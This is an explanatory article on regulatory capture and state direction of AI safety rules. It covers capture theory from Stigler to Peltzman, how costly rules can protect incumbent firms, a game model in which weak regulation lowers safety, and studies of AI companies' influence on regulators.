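# Regulatory capture and state direction of AI safety rules

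## What are regulatory capture and state direction, and which AI safety rules are in dispute?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator, or a rule that covers it, away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. State direction is a government's use of rules, purchases, funding or informal pressure to decide what companies build and release and what researchers study. Economists and political scientists developed the theory of capture by studying railways, trucking and airlines. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to adopt AI safety rules, meaning requirements that bind developers, formally or in practice, and that officials justify by the harm an AI model could do.

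Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Only a few companies build them, and those companies know more about their models than any official does, which gives them considerable influence when officials write the rules. Governments have come to see these models as a security matter, which gives them their own reason to control who gets them. Both companies and governments can shape safety rules to serve purposes that have little to do with safety.

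### Did the industry buy the regulator or win it over?

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that covers them, and that it exists mainly for their benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways. It can ask for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or official price-fixing. Politicians oblige because the people who pay barely notice. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that voters have little incentive to learn about a proposal that costs each of them a little, while the firms that stand to gain have good reason to pay for campaigns.

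Stigler's main worked example was limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every US state had by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, which is where trucks competed hardest. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. One rule in Texas and Louisiana is hard to explain by road safety. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

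Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article. Many people use it for a different process, in which a legislature sets up an agency to protect the public and the industry later wins it over. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described this process as a life cycle, in which regulatory commissions pass from youth through a listless maturity to a feeble old age. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, would reserve the word "capture" for this case. In Posner's sense, it implies a war that the firms have won, "turning the agency into their vassal". A law that legislators intended from the start to shield firms from competition would not count as capture under this definition.

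The most helpful definition of capture for AI comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). It treats capture as a result or a process in which regulation, whether in the statute or in its application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This can include a statute that an industry obtained at the outset or an agency that it wore down over decades. The definition excludes cases where officials make a mistake or gradually adopt the industry's way of thinking without anyone having worked to bring that about, even if the industry benefits greatly.

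Carpenter and Moss also differ from Stigler over how bad capture usually is. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced. Stigler and many who followed him took capture as a reason to deregulate. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most capture is weak, in which case it makes more sense to repair rules than to repeal them. The history since 1971 gives them some support. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications within about a decade of Stigler's article, and that it adopted extensive environmental rules over industry's opposition. Neither would be expected if industries reliably got the regulation they wanted.

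### Three complaints under one word

People who say that companies have captured an AI rule may mean that it is too weak, that it shuts out rivals, or that it puts the wrong goals first. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists all three among the possible outcomes of capture in AI policy.

Capture can weaken regulation through lax rules, exemptions for particular companies, or a lack of enforcement, or it can prevent a rule from being made at all. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it has driven most talk of capture in recent decades, rather than the kind that worried Stigler. In the United States, it can happen through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A weak federal rule that preempts a stronger state one leaves the industry less regulated than before. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan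 draft bill in Congress that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Whether that would be corrosive depends on what replaced those laws and who had pushed for the change.

The complaint about rivals is closer to Stigler's argument. An incumbent (a firm already established in a market) may welcome a costly rule if the cost falls harder on new entrants and so acts as a barrier to entry. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects this of technology-specific laws in general, because large technology companies are the best-organised group involved when legislators write them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is also wary of a central AI regulator, argues instead that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that pressure on a regulator could just as easily come from teachers,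 doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens.

The complaint about goals is the hardest to judge. A rule can be strict and open to newcomers but still focus on the harms that are cheapest for companies to address. Wei and colleagues cite the trade-off between safety and justice as an example. In 17 interviews, they asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and harm prevention. With that much disagreement, nearly any rule will seem to somebody to favour the wrong goal.

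Critics may object that a rule is too weak or that it shuts out rivals, and these complaints call for conflicting remedies. A weak rule needs to be strengthened, whereas the usual remedy for a rule that shuts out rivals is to loosen it, at least for small firms. Wei and colleagues found that commentators on AI mostly use "capture" to mean shutting out rivals. But most of the people they interviewed feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

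### When the government does the steering

In state direction, the government influences the industry, and this can happen with or without capture. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. This was state direction, and nobody supposes that the government was captured. The two combine if a company persuades officials to use their powers against its competitor or to buy only its products. Capture can also occur with almost no state direction, as when companies talk legislators out of a rule and continue to decide for themselves what to release.

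State direction can be legitimate. An elected government that holds back a dangerous model may be doing what the public wants. State direction becomes suspect when safety is a pretext, such as for punishing one company or favouring another, and accusations of pretext are common on all sides. When the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into a new body in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a Commerce Department statement of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". A year later, critics were making a similar complaint about Lutnick's own government. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the administration prefers to regulate through broad executive discretion, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Discretion makes a pretext hard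 to detect because outsiders can't compare a private request with its stated purpose, as they can with a published rule.

### The rules and the parties

Safety rules for AI come in several kinds, and a single law often combines them. From lightest to heaviest:

- Disclosure rules make a developer publish information, such as its safety policy or its test results, and leave the public to judge it.
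- Incident reporting rules make a developer tell a government office when something specified goes wrong with a model, usually by a deadline.
- Outside audit brings in an evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer, to test the model or to check whether the developer keeps to its own safety policy.
- A threshold is a level of computing power, revenue or capability above which duties apply. It adds no duty itself, but moving the number can free or bind a whole group of companies. Wei and colleagues report industry attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced.
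- Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until a government body has approved it.
- Export control forbids a company to supply foreigners with a product without the government's permission. The government can apply it to a model already in use, as it did with Fable 5.

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models that rely mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. The fiercest American dispute is over whether a licensing system already exists. President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Critics say the result is de facto licensing, because firms wait for approval in practice even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump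 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), agree on this despite their quite different politics.

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and mostly keep the trained parameters private. Makers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. They therefore cannot recall a model after release. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. METR, an American nonprofit, is the best-known independent evaluator of how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

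The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since renamed it CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though some notices still use the older acronym. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

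CAISI is hard to classify as a case of regulatory capture. It tests companies' models for dangers, serves as the industry's main point of contact in government, and has orders to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. According to Wei and colleagues, one structural outcome of capture can be an agency that has a double mandate but fulfills only half of it. But Lutnick, a government official, gave CAISI its instructions. Without evidence that companies got him to do so, the arrangement looks more like state direction.

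### What a charge of capture has to show

A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because their own costs would stay the same while competitors had to catch up. Such a company would have a motive to support the rule and would gain from it, but the rule might still be a good one.

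To establish capture, a critic has to show that a company influenced the rule, that the rule departs from the public interest, and that the company gains from it. Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that the industry intended the departure.

A clause that changed after a company asked for the change would be good evidence of influence. Predictions and motives are not enough. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the commission would favor the railways more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only what one interested lawyer expected.

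Carpenter and Moss do not insist on one measure of the public interest. Some people would go by what majorities repeatedly vote for, and others by the calculations of welfare economics. But Carpenter and Moss do insist that the critic commit to an account that could turn out to be false. For example, someone can check the claim that a threshold exempts models that can do the very harm the law is about, but no one can check the claim that a law serves Big Tech until the critic says how.

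Gain is the easiest of the three to show, but it is the weakest evidence of capture. Every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed", as the economist Roger Noll warned in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits shows how hard the test is to meet. The railways gained from low limits, and it is fairly clear that they influenced the rules in Texas and Louisiana. The wider argument is weaker in showing that the limits departed from the public interest. Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people and a looser limit was reasonable. Stigler's figures cannot rule this out.

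A test this strict will miss some real cases, since much lobbying happens in private. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common at present. The test is also hard to apply to AI rules that legislators are still debating, because there is no outcome to judge yet. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. California and New York had not yet passed their frontier-model laws, so there was little regulation to capture.

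## When does a safety rule protect established firms?

Between 1971 and 1983, economists worked out how a costly rule can benefit an established firm by hurting its rivals more than it hurts the firm itself. Their theory is useful for judging AI rules because it sets out the conditions under which an established firm gains, and many rules don't meet them.

### Why industries ask for control over entry

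Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that those strong enough to get cash from the treasury often ask for something else because cash attracts newcomers. American oil refiners, for example, had limits on imported oil that cost consumers about $5 billion a year by Stigler's figures, roughly twice the cash payment that would have satisfied the refiners equally well. The refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with everyone who then built a refinery. Stigler therefore proposed, as a general hypothesis, that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

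The clearest case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938. For four decades, an airline needed the board's certificate to fly scheduled routes between states. Stigler reported that by 1971 the board had not allowed any new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) to start up. The existing airlines also received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies through 1968, which they did not have to share with new trunk lines. Trucking firms had similar protection. Regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

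Even Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, came to dislike its system of airline regulation. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* (1979), he argued that regulated monopoly combines the evils of monopoly with a stifled profit motive, and that it tempts officials to use prices to redistribute income. Congress voted in 1978 to end the board's control over which airlines could enter the market.

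A safety rule protects established firms most when it requires a licence that newcomers can't get. An airline that already held a certificate paid little to comply, while a newcomer without one could not enter the market. Those certificates governed which airlines could compete on which routes, not whether aircraft were safe, so the board's record is stronger evidence of the risks of licensing powers in general than of the risks of safety licences. Most AI safety rules only impose costs, and whether those costs protect any firm depends on who pays them and how prices change.

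### Why no industry gets everything it wants

Stigler admitted that industries rarely get the most profitable form of regulation, but he treated the limits on what they could get as side issues. Small firms, for instance, do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import system, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

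The economist Sam Peltzman made them central. In the model that Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, built on Stigler's work, a regulator wants the largest possible political majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from the regulation, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes the regulator. Raising the price that consumers pay to the industry increases both f and h, but each extra dollar adds less support and more opposition than the one before. The regulator stops raising the price when the added support and opposition balance, which happens below the price that would maximize the industry's profit. An industry therefore gets less from a regulator than it would from a well-run private cartel, even if nobody else shares the benefits.

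Peltzman showed that a regulator who can treat groups of consumers differently may subsidise prices for some by charging others more, and may tax some producers even while most producers gain. The regulator therefore usually serves a mixed coalition. For AI, this predicts that a rule the leading developers helped to write will still contain provisions they dislike and concessions to smaller companies. Finding such concessions in a law therefore doesn't show that the leading developers had no influence.

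Peltzman's limit depends on the losers noticing their losses. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a situation in which they may not. Baptists have moral reasons for supporting laws against selling alcohol, while bootleggers support the same laws because they gain business when legal sellers close. The Baptists argue for the laws in public, so the bootleggers can profit without having to do so themselves. The two groups need not even speak to each other.

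R Street, an American think tank that favours private governance of AI, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but argues that public worry about AI makes a self-serving rule look responsible and so politically easier to support. In Peltzman's terms, the worry lowers h. R Street also argues that the developers would value protection because they face strong competition. The lead in generative AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80% since 2023.

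All of this is plausible, but R Street doesn't name an AI rule that a developer obtained this way. Yandle's theory also doesn't cover whether the Baptists are right. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a rule against releasing it may be worth having even if it benefits one of the developer's rivals.

### When higher costs pay for themselves

In a 1983 article, Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a firm can do better by raising its rivals' costs than by cutting prices to drive them out. Economists had mostly worried about price cutting, which is expensive for the firm and pays off only if the competitors leave and stay away. Regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs. The rivals then charge more or sell less, and the firm can raise its own prices at once.

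In its simplest form, the incumbent gains from a rule when

Δp × q > C

where Δp is the rise in the market price caused by rivals' higher costs, q is the incumbent's own output, and C is what the incumbent itself pays to comply. In words, the extra money the incumbent collects on everything it sells has to exceed its own compliance bill. (This holds the incumbent's output constant. If it also wins customers from its rivals, the profit on those sales counts too.)

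A rule's effect on prices depends on the kind of cost it imposes. If it adds a cost to every unit sold, rivals raise their prices and Δp is positive straight away. A fixed annual cost, such as the cost of an audit, is the same however much a firm sells, so it gives a firm that stays in the market no reason to change its price. It raises prices only if it makes some firm leave or keeps another from entering.

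Suppose a safety rule costs every developer a fixed $10 million a year. The market has three firms, each earning a 10% profit on revenue. These figures are invented.

| | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Profit before the rule | $5 million | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |
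| Profit after the rule, at the old prices | −$5 million | $40 million | $4.99 billion |

The third row also shows how much each firm would have to raise its prices to get its money back. For the large firm, the increase is two cents per $100.

The small firm now loses money and closes. It made about a thousandth of the market's sales, so suppose prices rise by a thousandth. The large firm collects an extra $50 million, pays its $10 million, and comes out $40 million ahead. The middle firm is just as established, but because it is smaller, it collects only an extra $500,000 and ends up $9.5 million worse off.

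The large firm may not gain, though. If the remaining firms serve the small firm's customers at the old price, Δp is zero. Even if the large firm picked up all $50 million of those sales, it would make only $5 million on them, half of its compliance bill. It profits from the rule only if prices rise or if the small firm was a serious future threat. The second condition is more realistic in a young industry, but a single-year calculation leaves it out.

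If the rule exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and stays open, so prices don't change. The large firm still pays $10 million but gains nothing, so it has no competitive reason to want the rule. The middle firm also still pays, because its revenue is exactly $500 million.

The exemption does create a new obstacle at $500 million in revenue. A firm with revenue of $499 million makes a profit of $49.9 million and owes nothing. With another $1 million in revenue, it would owe $10 million a year, and it would need revenue of about $600 million to be as profitable as before. Some firms would stay just below that threshold. This helps the large firm a little, because its most likely challengers are the firms that have to cross the threshold. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by phasing the duties in.

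### Would these costs matter at the frontier?

Defenders of AI safety rules reply that the fee need not be flat. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) concedes that heavy compliance costs can entrench the large laboratories, because only they can afford them, and proposes duties that grow with a model's capability. It also suggests free compliance software and grants for academic and non-profit developers. If costs rise in proportion to revenue, the large firm in the example loses its advantage of size. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would take $50,000 from the small firm and $50 million from the large one.

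Lawmakers sometimes have to choose between a rule that scales with risk and one that spares small firms. A company with 20 employees could release a dangerous model. A rule based on capability would cover the company, perhaps at a cost it couldn't afford, while an exemption based on revenue would leave it out. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses rules that would apply to a developer once its total yearly spending on AI research, or its total computing power, passed some level. Such rules protect newcomers well, but they work as a safety measure only as long as dangerous capabilities remain expensive.

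Small firms that are exempt when a safety law passes may not stay exempt for long, even if the law doesn't change. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a capability that is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. It also warns that a fixed threshold based on today's frontier models will later cover many more models, including some from firms that can't afford to comply. Legislators can raise the threshold as the frontier moves, but then the law no longer covers models as capable as the ones that originally worried them.

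Another reply is that compliance costs are trivial next to the cost of training. A company that can't find $10 million for audits could hardly have trained a frontier model. This seems right for frontier developers, at least if compliance costs are close to that hypothetical figure. If training costs $1 billion, compliance adds 1%, and the barrier to entry is the cost of training. More generally, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that safety oversight slows AI development so much that countries must give up oversight to stay competitive.

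A fixed compliance cost is a larger burden for firms behind the frontier. If the cost of matching a billion-dollar model falls tenfold a year, a newcomer could match it for $10 million two years later, and a fixed $10 million compliance cost would double the cost of entry. Companies that adapt someone else's model also spend less on training, so the same compliance cost would be a larger share of their spending. A rule that covers only the newest and largest models should therefore protect established firms very little, but a broad rule, or one that isn't updated as costs fall, could protect them a good deal.

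### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule can move costs between a developer and its customers, as well as between rivals selling the same thing. In one game-theoretic model, such a rule also makes the product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study a game with two main players. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising medical notes.

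The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, or both. The generalist then chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist moves last and can add to either but can't reduce them. The product's revenue rises with its performance and safety, and the generalist and specialist share it in agreed proportions. Each tries to maximize its share minus its costs, which grow with the square of what it invests. Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

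An earlier version of the work, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), includes a case simple enough to do by hand. Only safety matters, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the players split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625, and keeps 0.1875.

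Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the specialist will do all the work to reach 0.49 rather than walk away from the small profit that remains (about 0.005). The generalist collects 0.245 with no costs, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

In this example safety falls slightly, while the generalist's profit rises by almost a third and the specialist loses about 97% of its profit. With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same kind of effect, and near the bottom of that range safety falls by almost a quarter. A large developer could have good reason to favour a mild rule on the companies that build products with its model, even though the rule shuts no competitor out.

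The 2026 version proves that some rule would backfire in every game of this type where costs grow with the square of investment and both players would have invested in safety and performance without a rule. A rule never backfires if it covers only the generalist, or if it sets the floor above the level of safety that the market would have reached without it.

Stronger rules on both players can have the opposite effect. In the simple case, suppose the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1. Safety doubles, and each player's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked this outcome without a rule, but neither could trust the other to pay for its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation, though firms that wanted to hurt their rivals would say much the same in public.

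Laufer and colleagues present the backfiring result as proof that such an effect can exist, and they warn against drawing policy advice directly from the model. When they let the players bargain over how to split revenue, backfiring still occurred, but only for a narrow set of rules and with modest losses of safety. They mostly study a single specialist with no competitors.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) adds competition among the downstream firms and finds that a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, because these firms make up enough of the difference when the developer invests less. The order of events probably also matters. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it has a worse product to sell if it invests less in safety, whereas in the game of Laufer and colleagues the split of revenue is settled before the generalist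 invests.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, a very strict rule could also push the developer out of the market. Still, both models support putting at least some of the duty on the company that trains the AI. In Tsoy's, the developer tends to invest too little when left alone, because its customers don't pay it for all the benefits.

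### Is AI unusually easy to capture?

The theory describes which rules would protect incumbents, but not whether officials are likely to adopt them. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Metcalf defines capture broadly, as any organisation using its economic or political power to obtain regulations that unjustly enrich it. Dickinson condenses Metcalf's reasons to three: AI changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

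The speed of change matters because rules go out of date and officials need someone to explain what has changed. Dickinson adds that American agencies have come to avoid formal rulemaking, which is slow and legally risky, and to rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement. These are harder for outsiders to follow than a published rule, but not for a company that talks to the agency every week.

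The gap in knowledge gives companies a say in how a law defines its terms. R Street points out that they could use this influence to have developers and users defined so that the costs fall on someone else. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the generalist would gain a lot from a definition that held only the specialist responsible.

Concentration matters because the largest companies have already paid to set up their lobbying operations. The firms that a barrier to entry would hurt most may not exist yet, in which case they have no lobbyists.

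These are good reasons to expect influence, but it could push in either direction. A company that understands the technology better than the regulator can use that advantage to get a rule that burdens its rivals, or to persuade officials that no rule is workable. The limit that Peltzman described also still applies. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and only 25% rated the benefits as high. Voters who are that wary may punish a politician who seems to be doing favours for AI companies, although they may also accept almost any rule that is labelled a safety measure. Metcalf's case for caution is a strong argument for checking who wrote each definition and exemption, but a much weaker argument against having rules.

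### The absence of a rule can be the captured outcome

A large company may profit most from having no safety rule at all, a possibility that troubled the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Companies can also argue for delay on safety grounds. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 about a proposed California law that the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluation was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. OpenAI had also called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023, when it urged the government to help them mature. The argument may well be correct, since a law that depends on a bad test could do harm, but the companies that benefit from the delay are also best placed to say when the science is ready.

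Salop and Scheffman's condition also implies that a company should oppose a rule if its compliance cost exceeds the price rise multiplied by its output. A LessWrong forum post, *reverse regulatory capture*, says that the AI industry seems to be lobbying for stricter rules, but gives the counterexample that OpenAI lobbied in the EU to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category. If OpenAI had expected the duties in that category to crush its competitors, it would have had some reason to welcome them, but it apparently expected them to cost more than they would bring in. This is evidence against the claim that those duties benefited OpenAI. Other clauses in the law still could have, because a company can oppose a bill as a whole while working to keep a definition that hurts someone else.

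## What have studies found about AI companies' influence on regulators?

Most lobbying happens in private, so there is no full record of what AI companies ask officials for or what they get. Researchers have relied on experts' recollections, news stories, written comments to agencies, the companies' published arguments, and the spending reports that American law requires. These sources provide plenty of evidence that companies try to influence AI policy, but much less that any particular rule changed as a result.

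### What policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

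In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials worry about and which solutions they consider. For example, companies tell legislators that regulation would make America lose the AI race with China. They also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

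Advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which researchers depend on companies for money or for computing power that universities can't afford, came up in ten. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Information management, such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, came up in nine interviews.

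These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much policy changed because of it. The table may have prompted some of the answers, and the sample wasn't random. Some of the influence may also be harmless. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

The interviews are more useful when the experts describe a specific request. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Readers could check that account against drafts of the law.

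### Counting attempts in the news

A larger study with more alarming conclusions came out in June 2026. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. They sort 27 mechanisms into five categories:

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
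| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to companies or own a stake in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing law, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, hyping technology |

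The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used them to test the categories. For the other 75, it searched Google News for AI policy stories around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Of the 24,629 results, it kept only Reuters stories whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulation", discarded those that looked irrelevant, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

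The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. All 25 forum articles contained at least one mechanism, as expected, since the researchers had collected them with capture in mind. The same was true of 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

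The articles were also hard to label consistently. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This made the final list more careful, but another team might well have arrived at a different one.

The bigger problem is that Birhane and colleagues define capture broadly. Outside the discourse category, they found elusion of law most often, and it includes disputes over copyright, privacy and labour law. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but that doesn't mean it has steered a regulator. Another mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", would also fit an official who had come to the same view independently. Neither alone would meet Carpenter and Moss's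 test for capture.

News coverage also can't show whether an attempt succeeded. A company that quietly persuades an official to drop a clause before the draft comes out may get no coverage, while one that complains loudly and loses may get a dozen stories. A count of stories therefore measures how visible an attempt was, and the most successful attempts could be the least visible. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results don't show causal effects on regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what their count can support.

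The study is better evidence of how people argue about AI rules than of companies' influence on regulators. Nearly half of the articles contained a narrative that the team thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). All 11 narratives on the list are arguments for fewer, later or softer rules.

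### Do companies bury regulators in information?

An American agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and consider them before deciding. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how this duty can lead to "information capture", in which a well-resourced company gains control over the decision even if everything it submits is true. The company can submit so much technical material that officials struggle to get through it, while groups without their own engineers and lawyers can't check or answer it.

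AI seems like an obvious setting for regulatory capture, because companies know more about the technology than officials do. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal dockets (agency files on proposed rules or requests for information). From 13,698 comments, they kept the 2,664 that were at least two pages long and weren't mass mailings. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

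A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources other commenters cited for each one a business cited.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
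| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

(The differences from business are not statistically significant for trade associations' research articles or for the legal sources of universities and government bodies.)

Business comments contained less technical evidence than those from every other group except individuals, and they mostly cited websites. This suggests that companies were not flooding agencies with technical evidence. Wei and colleagues' interviews also suggest this, since only one expert mentioned information overload. The example was the large number of industry comments on a voluntary framework from NIST.

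About half of business comments cited the company's own research, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 commenters, including businesses, civil society groups and universities, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. If anyone is giving regulators a narrow range of evidence through comments, it may be these few organisations rather than industry in general.

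These findings count against the simple claim that companies capture AI regulators through public comments alone, but they don't fully test Wagner's theory. Wagner was concerned with the total amount of information, and comparing comments at equal length removes part of that. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments, and trade associations often represent the same firms. Tran and colleagues also left out appended reports, where a company might put its longest material. A developer could also provide evidence without citing anything, by describing the results of an unpublished test, and an official might find that more useful than a list of articles.

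The study also doesn't cover private meetings, which companies can get far more easily than most of the public. Companies that can talk to the agency directly have less need to submit well-referenced comments.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also influence rules through the technology they build and the way they describe it. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that techniques meant to protect people can also help companies resist regulation. They divide these uses into avoidance, which puts an activity outside an existing law, and change, which influences future laws.

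Encryption is an example of avoidance. It protects users' privacy, but a messaging company that can't read its users' messages also can't hand them over to investigators. In its comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google asked for priority for privacy-enhancing technologies and noted that this would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets.

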